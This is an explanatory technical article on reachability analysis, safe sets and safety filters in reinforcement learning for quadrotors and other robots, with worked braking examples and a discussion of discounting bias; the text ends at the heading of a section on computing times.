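# Safe sets and reachability for reinforcement learning on quadrotors and other high-dimensional robots: the limits of current methods

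## Safe sets and how reinforcement learning uses them

Reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that computes which situations a machine can reach from its current one. For a robot, the most useful result is a safe set, which contains the situations from which it can still avoid a crash, fall or other failure. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. Learned controllers can fly drones and move walking robots well, but there is no guarantee that they will never do something disastrous. A safe set can serve as a check on such a controller. Reinforcement learning can also estimate safe sets that would take too much computation to find exactly.

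Three difficulties limit the use of safe sets in reinforcement learning on quadrotors, legged robots and multi-fingered hands. The computation needed to find an exact safe set rises steeply with the number of variables that describe the robot. Safe sets are often smaller than they need to be, which prevents the robot from doing things it could safely do. And a set that is accurate in simulation can be less accurate on the physical robot.

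### States, margins and safe sets

*The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), defines a robot's state as the variables needed to predict how it will behave. The number of these variables is the state dimension. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, usually has twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation (roll, pitch and yaw) and angular velocity. Many engineers instead describe orientation with a quaternion, which uses four numbers and avoids the breakdown of the three angles at certain orientations. This raises the dimension to 13. The rotor commands are the action, not part of the state. Leaving out a variable can hide a danger. For example, a drone tipped on its side may crash where a level drone with the same position and velocity would not.

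The failure set contains the states that the robot must never enter. For a drone, these are the states in which it touches a wall or the ground. A safety margin is a function ℓ(x) of the state x that is positive outside the failure set, negative inside it and zero on the border. For a drone, the distance to the nearest obstacle is a natural choice. For a robot hand that moves objects between its fingers, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 m minus the distance between the object and the base of the hand, so the margin becomes negative once the object has fallen.

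A positive margin means only that nothing has gone wrong yet. An action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which no later action prevents failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. What one needs is a number that covers the future as well. The safety value of a state x is the lowest margin that will occur from x on, if the controller acts as well as it can against the worst disturbance:

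V(x) = max over π, min over d, min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x at time t)

Here π ranges over policies, rules that pick an action for every state. The disturbance d ranges over everything the designer allows for, such as wind, worn motors and model errors, and t ranges over all times from now on. If V(x) is positive, some policy keeps the robot out of the failure set for good; if it is negative, the worst disturbance causes a failure whatever the policy does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat the calculation as a game in which the disturbance adapts to the controller's choice at every instant. They do this because, although wind does not adapt, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller chose. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability obtains V by solving this game's partial differential equation or its discrete-time counterpart.

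The maximal safe set consists of all states from which some policy can avoid failure, that is, the states with a positive safety value. The safe set of a particular policy contains only the states from which that policy avoids failure, so it lies inside the maximal safe set and can be much smaller. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the robot cannot avoid failure within a given horizon, such as two seconds, under the worst disturbance. The tube grows with the horizon, and the states that it never includes make up the maximal safe set. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, whose states lead into the failure set at exactly the end of the horizon. The tube is the right object for safety because a simulated drone that flies through a thin pole after one second may be well clear of it after two.

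Terms and sign conventions vary between publications. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses "safe set" for everything outside the failure set and calls the maximal safe set the largest feasible set. It also uses the opposite sign, so a positive value means a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the maximal safe set the viability kernel.

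### A vehicle that brakes before a wall

A vehicle flies straight at a wall. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is s, and it can brake at a. There is no wind. The state has two variables, s and v, and the safety margin is simply the distance. At full braking the vehicle stops after a time v/a. Its average speed until then is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). No other way of flying keeps it further from the wall, and its safety value is therefore

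V(s, v) = s − v²/(2a)

as long as it moves towards the wall. (If it moves away, it will never be closer than it is now, and the value is just s.) The vehicle is safe when s exceeds v²/(2a). At 4 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking it stops after one second and needs 2 m. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same border for a car and a wall. They label the states beyond it, in which the car has hit nothing but can no longer stop in time, as inevitable collision states.

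With the same brakes, three vehicles compare as follows:

| Distance | Speed | Braking distance | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4 m/s | 2 m | +1 m |
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 4.5 m | −1.5 m |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m | +0.5 m |

Two of the vehicles are 3 m from the wall and have the same margin, but the one moving at 6 m/s will hit the wall 0.63 seconds later, at about 3.5 m/s, even under full braking. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least 4.5 m from the wall, a quarter of a second earlier. The slow vehicle is a third as far from the wall and in no danger. A rule that required 2 m of clearance would stop the slow vehicle and let the fast one continue. Distance alone doesn't determine whether a vehicle can stop in time, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

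The same numbers illustrate the other sets. The state at 3 m and 6 m/s is in the backward reachable tube for a horizon of one second but not for half a second, because full braking delays the impact to 0.63 seconds. A policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the state at 3 m and 4 m/s is in the maximal safe set but not in that policy's safe set.

The stopping distance of a real quadrotor is harder to calculate, because the vehicle brakes by tilting backwards so that its rotors push against the motion. Braking at 4 m/s² at constant height takes a tilt of about 22 degrees. If the quadrotor is moving at 4 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to tilt and doesn't slow down until the tilt is complete, it needs another 0.8 m to stop. The tilting time depends on the current angles and angular velocities, so the calculation has to include them. A tailwind also lengthens the distance.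 The full model has no formula as short as v²/(2a), and Bansal and colleagues explain that the computation needed to find the safety value on a grid grows exponentially with the state dimension.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the task controller and the motors. It passes on the task controller's action while the robot is safe, and changes or replaces it otherwise. The task controller can be of any kind. For example, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter for autonomous and assisted racing that accepts commands from any control algorithm.

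In every control cycle, the filter reads the state and the action that the task controller proposes. It predicts the state that this action would produce one cycle later and computes or estimates the safety value there. If that value is above a small threshold, the filter passes the action to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes another action.

Suppose the vehicle is flying at 4 m/s toward a wall 2.25 m away, and the task controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The current state is safe, with a value of +0.25 m. But at twenty control cycles a second, the vehicle would be 2.05 m from the wall one cycle later, moving at 4.1 m/s with a braking distance of 2.10 m. The value there would be −0.05 m, so the filter rejects the command.

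A switching filter then hands control to a fallback controller, ideally the one that achieves the maximum in the formula for V, which here means braking at the full 4 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues describe such a system on the F-16 fighter jet. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and keeps control until the path is clear. A filter that returns control as soon as the state looks safe again can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators and makes the ride rough.

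The other common design changes the action as little as possible. Each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem: among all actions that meet a safety condition, take the one closest to the proposal. The condition usually comes from a control barrier function, a function whose permitted rate of decrease keeps the robot inside a chosen safe set. In the braking example V itself will do. Let it shrink no faster than αV, where α is a constant that the designer picks. Under an acceleration u towards the wall, V changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a), so the condition becomes

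u ≤ a(αV/v − 1)

Suppose α is 4 per second and the vehicle flies toward the wall at 4 m/s. At 4 m from the wall the acceleration limit is 4 m/s², so the filter allows the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s². At 3 m the limit is zero, and the vehicle may coast but not speed up. At 2.5 m it has to brake at 2 m/s², and at 2 m with full force. The filter therefore intervenes early and gradually. A switching filter would leave the task controller alone almost to the end and then brake hard. But the gradual design needs derivatives of the barrier function and generally more computing power on board, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

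Chuang and colleagues train a different kind of learned filter, a network that adds a correction to each action of a fixed task policy. A weight sets how cautious the result is. The filter does not have to search over actions at run time.

The filter needs the safety value or a substitute for it. One substitute is a backup controller that the filter simulates ahead of time. The filter accepts an action if, from the resulting state, the simulated backup manoeuvre avoids the failure set and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a hover in free space. In effect, the filter uses the safe set of the backup policy instead of the maximal one, so it intervenes in some states where a better manoeuvre could still have avoided failure. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind by the sets in which each stays inactive.

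How much a filter must interfere therefore depends on the safe set it uses. Hsu and colleagues state as a proposition that, given the exact maximal safe set, there is a filter that overrides only those actions that could take the robot out of the set at the next step. They call it the perfect, or least restrictive, filter. A filter that uses a smaller set also blocks harmless actions, while one whose set wrongly includes states from which failure is unavoidable intervenes too late.

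### What reinforcement learning contributes

Safe reinforcement learning uses learning for three purposes: to train a task controller that a filter then supervises, to estimate the safety value, or to train a single controller that does its task under a reachability constraint. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

When learning supplies only the task controller, any assurance of safety has to come from the filter. Hsu and colleagues show that putting the perfect filter inside the simulated robot turns a problem with a safety constraint into an ordinary one without it, because the filter intercepts every unsafe action before it takes effect. A standard learning algorithm can then optimise the task without accounting for safety. The filter can also be added after training, as Chuang and colleagues do with their robot hand, whose policy they freeze first. Their filter is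 itself a trained network, so the hand relies on learning for its safety too.

The safety value can be learned in much the same way as the value in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the sum of future rewards from each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates that sum by repeatedly comparing the estimate at one state with the reward received plus the estimate at the next. The safety value obeys a rule of the same form, with a minimum in place of the sum. Without disturbances, a state's value is the smaller of its own margin and the best value that any action can reach in one step. A neural network can learn from this rule using sampled transitions, with no grid or equations of motion, although in practice the training uses a discounted variant. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys these methods. Some of them account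 for disturbances by training a second policy as an opponent that pushes the robot towards failure. The training produces an estimate of V for the filter to check and a fallback controller that picks the action with the highest estimated value. Neither is exact, and errors in the estimate can lead to errors in the filter that relies on it.

The remaining use of safe sets is to train a single policy both to pursue its task and to stay safe, often with no filter. The older approach assigns a cost to every violation and maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of costs, with later ones discounted, below a threshold. If a crash adds 1 to the cost and the threshold is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred meets the condition. The threshold also needs tuning for each task. Yu and colleagues object that a car must keep its distance from other traffic at every time step, not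 just on average over the journey. Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), applies a condition to each starting state separately. From every starting state in the maximal safe set, the lowest margin along the trajectory must not fall below zero. From a state outside it, where some violation is certain, the policy ignores reward and minimises the worst violation.

The maximal safe set is unknown when training starts, so RCRL learns a penalty weight for each state. In states where no policy can meet the condition, the weight rises towards a cap and the reward stops mattering. In other states, the weight settles at a moderate value.

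RCRL assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Under random dynamics, almost every state carries some chance of failure, so a yes-or-no safe set is no longer useful. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presents RESPO, which replaces the set with the probability that the safest policy will ever violate the constraint from a given state. The higher this probability, the less weight RESPO gives to the reward in that state and the more it gives to the cost.

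When the robot is outside the safe set, RESPO also has the policy minimise the discounted sum of violations instead of the worst violation. For example, a drone that has strayed into a forbidden zone might be able either to leave by a route that takes it 0.5 m deep for one time step or to hover 0.4 m deep for ever. Hovering has the smaller worst violation, so it scores better under RCRL's objective. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the discounted sum is 40 for hovering and at most 0.5 for leaving. Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove for the deterministic case that, with a discount factor close enough to 1, their objective brings the robot back into the safe set whenever some policy can. The average-cost methods use the same sum but allow it to be above zero, whereas RESPO requires it to be zero wherever a policy without violations exists.

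### False-safe and false-unsafe errors

Any method that computes or learns a safe set can misclassify states in two ways. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe states (those that lead to failure) that the method classifies as safe, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of safe states that it classifies as unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues discuss these errors as missed detections and false alarms.

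In the braking example, both errors come from assuming the wrong braking deceleration. At a speed of 4 m/s, a method that assumes 5 m/s² puts the border at 1.6 m and wrongly classifies the states between 1.6 m and 2 m as safe. If it assumes 3 m/s², it puts the border at 2.67 m and rejects states between 2 m and 2.67 m from which the vehicle could have stopped.

Comparisons of false-safe rates depend on the denominator and on the controller used to determine which states lead to failure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tested states lead to failure and the method labels 20 of those 100 as safe. The false-safe rate is 20%, but dividing by all the tested states would give 2%. A simulated flight under one fallback policy tests only that policy's safe set. If the flight ends in a crash, a better policy might still have saved the robot.

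The false-unsafe rate measures conservatism, the second of the three limits. The false-safe rate measures the loss of accuracy on the physical robot only if the failures were recorded on that robot. In simulation, it measures the method's error relative to the simulator. The difference between the false-safe rates on the robot and in simulation reflects the gap between simulation and reality. Neither rate measures the first limit, the computing time and memory required, but this limit affects both rates because it leads engineers to replace exact methods with approximate ones.

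Eliminating one of the errors alone is easy. Hsu and colleagues note that, in a static environment, the collision-free states at rest already form a safe set, and a robot confined to it never collides because it never moves. The right balance between the errors depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues argue that for lift doors, failing to detect a passenger is far worse than stopping needlessly. For the F-16 system, false alarms mattered more than one might expect. One pilot told its developers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection in a real emergency.

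## Mathematical proofs: what they guarantee and what they assume

The safety value is defined over every combination of policy and disturbance, far too many to test individually. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the same value by solving a differential equation. A proof about the solution covers all states and all permitted disturbances, including combinations that no test would produce. But the proof applies to the physical robot only under conditions that are hard to meet and even harder to check. Most learning methods also solve a slightly different equation, and even its exact solution overestimates safety.

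### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

A model of the robot gives the rate at which its state changes, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where u is the control (the action, in reinforcement learning) and d is the disturbance. Let the safety problem end at time 0, so that t is negative and −t is the time left. With no time left, the lowest margin still to come is the present one, so V(x, 0) = ℓ(x). At earlier times the safety value satisfies

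min{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for the backward reachable tube. Bansal and colleagues derive the simpler version, without the comparison with ℓ, for the backward reachable set.

The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. The controller chooses u to make this rate as high as possible, and the disturbance then takes the permitted value that makes it lowest. The disturbance may depend on the control at the same instant, but not on later controls. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes because less time remains in which something can go wrong. While the lowest margin is still ahead, the two rates add up to zero, because that minimum stays the same until the robot reaches it. If the margin is lowest now, V equals ℓ and the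 term ℓ − V is zero instead. Over a long enough horizon, V often stops changing with t, and ∂V/∂t is then zero.

One can check this by hand for the braking vehicle. V = s − v²/(2a) rises by 1 m for every extra metre of distance and falls by v/a for every extra metre per second of speed. Moving towards the wall therefore lowers V at the rate v. Full braking cuts the speed at the rate a, which raises V at the rate (v/a) × a = v, so V stays constant. Gentler braking makes V fall. If the vehicle starts 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s and brakes fully, V stays at +1 m until the vehicle stops 1 m from the wall.

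V can also have creases, where it has no gradient. For example, a drone flying straight at a pole can pass it on either side, and V has a crease where both sides are equally good. The theory therefore uses the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that allows such creases.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the exact solution guarantees that a robot that starts anywhere outside the tube and applies the control that attains the maximum in the equation will stay out of the failure set for the whole horizon, under any disturbance within the bound. If the robot starts inside the tube, the disturbance can force a failure whatever control it applies. The solution therefore supplies both a safe set and a fallback controller, and its false-safe and false-unsafe rates are both zero relative to the model.

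### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that, apart from the disturbance, the robot moves as the model f predicts. Bansal and colleagues also require f to be bounded and to change only gradually with the state, so that each combination of starting state, control signal and disturbance signal produces exactly one trajectory. Walking robots fit this condition poorly at every footfall, because the impact changes their velocities almost instantly. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that engineers often compute safe sets in advance, because the computation takes so long, and assume perfect knowledge of the dynamics. A set computed this way can be inaccurate on the robot, and possibly dangerous. Their framework starts from a conservative set and updates it as the robot gathers data.

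The disturbance has to stay inside its bound at every instant. At 50 control steps a second, a bound that holds for 99.9% of the steps fails once every 20 seconds on average.

The proof assumes that the controller knows the exact state. Suppose the sensors put the vehicle 2.3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which gives a safety value of +0.3 m. If the vehicle is actually 2.2 m away and flying at 4.3 m/s, the value is −0.11 m and a collision is certain. The proof also assumes no delay between measuring the state and acting on it, unless the designer includes that delay in the model.

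Finally, the guarantee assumes that the equation for the value function V is solved exactly. Grids and neural networks only approximate V, and near the boundary of the safe set a small error can change the sign of V.

The guarantee holds for a physical robot only if, at every instant, the disturbance bound covers the difference between how the robot moves and how the model moves under the same control. Suppose a weak battery reduces the available braking from 4 to 3 m/s², which has the same effect as a disturbance of 1 m/s². If the bound is 1.5 m/s², the guarantee still holds as long as wind adds no more than 0.5 m/s². If the bound is 0.5 m/s², the theorem no longer applies, and the vehicle may or may not crash.

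Flight data can show that a disturbance bound is too small but cannot prove that it is large enough, because a later gust may exceed it. Some systems therefore learn the bound in flight. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) combines probabilistic with worst-case analysis, and its filter also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in the guarantee.

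### How the disturbance bound shrinks the safe set

The obvious precaution is to choose a generous bound, which makes the safe set smaller. Let the disturbance push the braking vehicle towards the wall with an acceleration of up to d. In the worst case it does so at full strength throughout the manoeuvre, so the net deceleration is a − d and the safety value becomes

V(s, v) = s − v²/(2(a − d))

With braking of 4 m/s², this gives:

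| Disturbance bound | Net deceleration | Distance needed at 4 m/s | Highest safe speed 6 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 4 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 8 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 0 | no finite distance | 0 |

The distance grows faster and faster as the disturbance bound approaches the braking power. Raising the bound from 0 to 2 m/s² adds 2 m, and raising it by another 1 m/s² adds 4 m more. At 4 m/s², any speed towards the wall is unsafe. Above that, the safe set is empty, because the disturbance could stop even a vehicle that is flying away, turn it round and push it into the wall.

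Each of these sets is correct, because for every excluded state some permitted disturbance causes a crash. The exclusions are conservative only relative to real wind, which rarely pushes in the worst direction at full strength for the whole manoeuvre. Under a disturbance bound of 3 m/s², the vehicle needs four seconds and 8 m to stop in the worst case. If a gust of that strength lasted only half a second, the vehicle would need about 3.4 m, even if the gust came at the start of braking, when it does the most harm. A model could reduce this conservatism by limiting the length of gusts, but it would need an extra state variable to record how long the current gust has lasted, which would increase the computation.

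A larger gap between simulation and reality requires a wider bound, and a wider bound rules out more of what the robot could safely do. If a vehicle's unmodelled effects approach its braking power, any bound wide enough to cover them is too restrictive to be useful.

### Probabilistic reachability

Ganai and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative, and they describe probabilistic reachability as an alternative. It replaces the bound with a probability distribution over disturbances. In place of the safety value it computes φ(x), the violation probability under the safest policy, which RESPO also uses. Inside the failure set φ is 1. Elsewhere it is the lowest average of φ at the next state that any action can produce:

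φ(x) = min over u of E[φ(x′)]

The designer then chooses an acceptable risk and treats states below it as safe.

In the braking example, let the disturbance be constant during each stop and vary between stops according to a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². At 4 m/s, the vehicle then needs 3.4 m to stop with 95% probability, 4.8 m for 99% and 8.8 m for 99.9%. The disturbance exceeds the braking deceleration of 4 m/s² with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. In those cases the vehicle can't stop at all, so no finite distance can reduce the risk to that level.

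But these numbers depend on how the disturbance behaves over time. If it took a new, independent value at each of 50 steps a second, most of the pushes would cancel out and about 2.3 m would be enough for 99.9%. The disturbance's strength at any single instant has the same distribution in both cases, so an engineer who measured only that distribution and assumed independence could allow 2.3 m where 8.8 m is needed. The worst-case bound doesn't depend on this assumption because it covers every pattern over time.

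The length of the mission also matters, because small risks accumulate. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) divides states into those from which some policy stays safe with probability 1 and those from which every policy has a positive probability of eventually violating the constraints. At 50 steps a second, a risk of one in a million per step amounts to 16% over an hour and 99% over a day.

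Ganai and colleagues also note that when the dynamics are random, their form of the reachability equation works only with a cost that records whether a violation occurs, so φ does not show how wide the margin was. They add that some other stochastic methods need direct access to a model, such as the probability density of another vehicle's future actions. A probabilistic approach removes much of the conservatism, but it needs a distribution that is accurate in its rare extremes and in its behaviour over time, which can be harder to establish than a bound.

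### Why learning needs a discount

For reinforcement learning, time advances in steps. Write V′ for the best value that the controller can secure at the next step against the worst disturbance. The safety Bellman equation is then

V = min(ℓ, V′)

A learning algorithm starts with a guess, substitutes it into the right side of the equation, and uses the result as its next guess. Repeating this is guaranteed to converge to a single answer if the update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by a fixed factor below 1. The safety Bellman update is not a contraction. If two guesses both lie below every margin and one is 5 lower than the other everywhere, the minimum selects V′ for both, and they still differ by 5 after the update.

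The equation also has false solutions. If no margin is lower than −10, setting V = −10 for every state satisfies it exactly, although this labels every state unsafe. When a drone hovers in free space with a margin of 1, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reduces to V = min(1, V), which every number up to 1 satisfies. If the network has wrongly assigned −0.5 to this state, the update never corrects the error.

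Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual remedy, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, V′)

Two guesses at V now give different results only through the term multiplied by γ. Taking a minimum or maximum can't enlarge a difference, so after each update the difference is at most γ times what it was. For the hovering drone, the only solution is V = 1. With γ = 0.99, an initial guess of −0.5 becomes positive after 41 updates. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove this contraction for a fixed policy with random dynamics and an adversarial disturbance in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

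### The bias of the discounted value

The solution of the discounted equation is not the safety value. Suppose a robot's margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure n steps ahead and −1 from then on. Its true safety value is −1 throughout. In the discounted equation the value at the moment of failure is also −1, and one step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ, or 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ, so that

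V = 1 − 2γⁿ

The same result follows if we treat γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability γⁿ, the episode lasts long enough for the failure to occur and receives a score of −1. Otherwise, it receives +1.

V is positive as soon as γⁿ is below one half. At γ = 0.99 this happens at 69 steps, so the method labels every failure 69 or more steps away as safe. At 50 steps a second that is 1.4 seconds. A higher γ moves the limit further away but slows down learning:

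| γ | Failures labelled safe from | At 50 steps a second | Updates that cut the initial error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.14 s | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1.4 s | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 14 s | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 139 s | 46,050 |

Each update in the last column is exact and covers all states. In practice, training often starts with a low γ and raises it.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe but never makes a safe state look unsafe, and this bias would remain even in a perfectly trained network. The discounted value is an average of the lowest margins over episodes of different lengths. Stopping an episode early cannot lower its minimum margin, so the average is never below the value for an episode that runs forever. Safe states therefore keep a positive value, and some unsafe states are given one too.

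The size of the bias depends on the margin the designer assigns to failure. If that margin is −0.1 instead of −1, the discounted equation labels states as safe even when failure is only 10 steps away. If it is −10, that distance rises to 239 steps. The true safe set is the same in all three cases. A large penalty for crashing therefore reduces the bias, but it also gives V a steep edge, which is harder for a network to fit.

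For the braking vehicle at 4 m/s, discounting with γ = 0.99 at 50 steps a second moves the border of the safe set from 2 m to about 1.7 m from the wall. A vehicle that began braking only at the new border would hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s. This calculation uses the distance to the wall as the margin and lets the simulated vehicle continue through the wall, where the margin is negative. If the simulation stopped the vehicle at the wall with a margin of zero, the discounted value would be positive at every distance.

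Discounting can also change which action looks best. Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, must choose between two canyons. One is narrow and leads out, with a margin of 0.2 all the way. The other is wide, with a margin of 1, but ends after 200 steps in a wall that the drone can't avoid. At γ = 0.99 the narrow canyon has a discounted value of 0.2 and the wide one 0.73, so the policy chooses the wide canyon, where the drone crashes. Ganai and colleagues list this possible conflict between the discounted and the true optimal control as a limitation of the learning methods.

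Probabilistic versions have the same problem. With a discount in the equation for φ, a crash that is certain in 200 steps appears as a 13% risk. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in tasks where the robot must reach a goal safely. Its certified lower bound on the probability of success shrinks by a factor of γ with every step, so the bound can be low for a long task even when the robot is likely to succeed. To compensate, the method adds a factor to its training objective.

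### Methods that avoid the bias

Much of the recent theory tries to secure convergence without moving the border. One approach applies the discount to the future margins themselves instead of averaging over episode lengths. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) introduced a discounted value of this general kind. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, regard it as only an approximation of the original problem, and they prove that a related equation has both properties: it is a contraction, and its solution has the correct sign. In one-step form, for a robot that must avoid failure, the equation is

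V = min(ℓ, γV′)

Multiplying a number by γ never changes its sign. In the countdown example V is now −γⁿ, which is negative however far away the failure is.

The value has the correct sign, but it no longer shows how large the safety margin is. If a robot stays safe forever, the discounted margins ahead of it shrink towards zero, and so does their minimum. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state therefore has a value of exactly 0, whether the robot is in open air or a centimetre from failure. Distant failures have values just below 0. At γ = 0.99, a network with an error of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish permanent safety from a failure 459 steps (9.2 seconds) away. That is still far better than 69 steps. But because no state has a positive value, a filter can't keep a safety buffer by intervening when V falls to a small positive threshold. A finite horizon keeps the safe values positive,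 although they shrink exponentially as the horizon lengthens.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two small systems without disturbances, a point mass with two state variables and a steered car with three. They trained with a known model of the dynamics. The point mass could eventually reach the target from every state, so only the car had a border between states from which it could and could not reach the target. The learned border closely matched a numerical solution. For tasks with a goal, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) applies the discount in the same way and includes disturbances. In its convention, a negative value means the robot can reach the goal without violating a constraint, even under the worst disturbance.

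Other methods do without the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards over a bounded period, so it doesn't need a contraction. The value with no time left is ℓ, and the value at each earlier step is computed from the one after it. This method still misses failures beyond the horizon, but the designer sets the horizon directly, and it doesn't depend on the penalty for crashing. *Contract2Reach* (2026) obtains a contraction from the way it discretises the undiscounted equation, and its solution converges to the original safety value. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one parameter to secure the contraction and another to control accuracy.

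Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely answered, in theory, the objection that a learned safety value must misplace the border of the safe set. But some papers, such as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), still use the older equation, and their results have its bias.

### Convergence and finite training

A contraction guarantees convergence when each update is exact and covers every state, but neural networks learn from samples and approximate each update. Ganai and colleagues point out that the methods RCRL and RESPO have convergence proofs, but that safety is difficult to guarantee after a limited number of training steps. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses accuracy on earlier states while it trains on new ones.

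The proofs for RCRL and RESPO require learning rates that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The value estimates for the current policy must also adapt faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the penalty weights. RESPO's estimate of the lowest achievable violation probability must adapt at a rate between those of the policy and the penalty weights. Under these conditions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum as the number of updates goes to infinity. This guarantee doesn't cover a training run that stops after ten million steps, and the theorem doesn't bound how far the resulting policy may be from a local optimum.

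Rao and colleagues' 2026 result has the same form. Their method learns a task value and a safety value together, at two speeds, and the resulting policy is safe at all times once both have converged. The proof covers finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, with a separate table entry for each combination. It doesn't cover the neural network versions, which had almost no safety violations in simulated control tasks.

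El-Hajj and colleagues say that convergence with a neural network remains an open question for their equation. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. If every update adds an error of at most ε, a contraction with factor γ keeps the accumulated error below ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 1, as large as the whole margin in the countdown example. Even this weak bound requires the error to stay within ε at every state, whereas training usually minimises the average squared error on sampled states. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rarely sampled states, which may be the ones the robot reaches in an emergency.

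### Returning to the safe set

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation guarantees safety only if the robot starts in the safe set. Outside that set, the safety value measures only the worst violation. Ganai and colleagues warn that a policy that minimises this value might therefore violate the constraint forever, as a drone would if it kept hovering inside a forbidden zone.

RESPO's sum of violations avoids this because it is undiscounted, so it is finite if the robot eventually returns to the safe set and stays there, and infinite if violations never end. But the sum is an ordinary cumulative cost, not a reachability value. Ganai and colleagues call for a reachability equation that could guarantee by itself that the robot returns.

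A designer might be able to use the discounted equations for reaching a goal by making the safe set the goal and dropping the constraint that the robot is going to violate anyway. The sign of the value would then show whether the robot could return to the safe set, but it wouldn't limit how badly the robot violated the constraint on the way. A complete solution would have to weigh the ability to return against the severity of the violation. Many failures make return impossible, such as a drone hitting the ground.

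### The discount and control barrier functions

A filter that adjusts actions gradually needs a control barrier function, and the discount that helps learning works against this requirement. The equation V = min(ℓ, γV′) implies that V is at most γV′, so the controller can keep the next value at or above V/γ. If γ is greater than 1, V may fall by a limited fraction at each step, as a barrier function permits. In the earlier braking example, V could shrink at a rate of 4 per second. At twenty control cycles a second, that corresponds to γ = 1.22 and a fall of up to 18% per cycle.

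If γ is less than 1, the same condition would require a positive V to grow at every step forever. No bounded function can do that, so the safe states in El-Hajj and colleagues' equation all end up with a value of zero. But a γ of 1 or more no longer shrinks the difference between two guesses of V. Ganai and colleagues conclude that learning a barrier function online in this way remains an open problem, because learning needs a γ below 1 and the barrier function needs a γ of at least 1.

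The exact undiscounted safety value (γ = 1) qualifies wherever it has a gradient, because from every safe state some control keeps the value from falling. The discounted value of Fisac and colleagues does not qualify, as the countdown example shows. It is slightly positive 69 steps before the crash and negative at 68, whatever action is taken, so a filter that relied on it would reach a point where no action met its condition.

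El-Hajj and colleagues start from a value function that earlier work designed as a barrier function, but their factor is below 1, so they recover the border of the safe set without the barrier property. Working backwards over a fixed period would avoid the need for a contraction and in principle allow a factor above 1, but errors could then grow with every step. At a rate of 4 per second, an error at the end of a two-second horizon could grow about 3,000-fold by the time the calculation reached the start.

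## Computing times: how exact methods scale with state dimension

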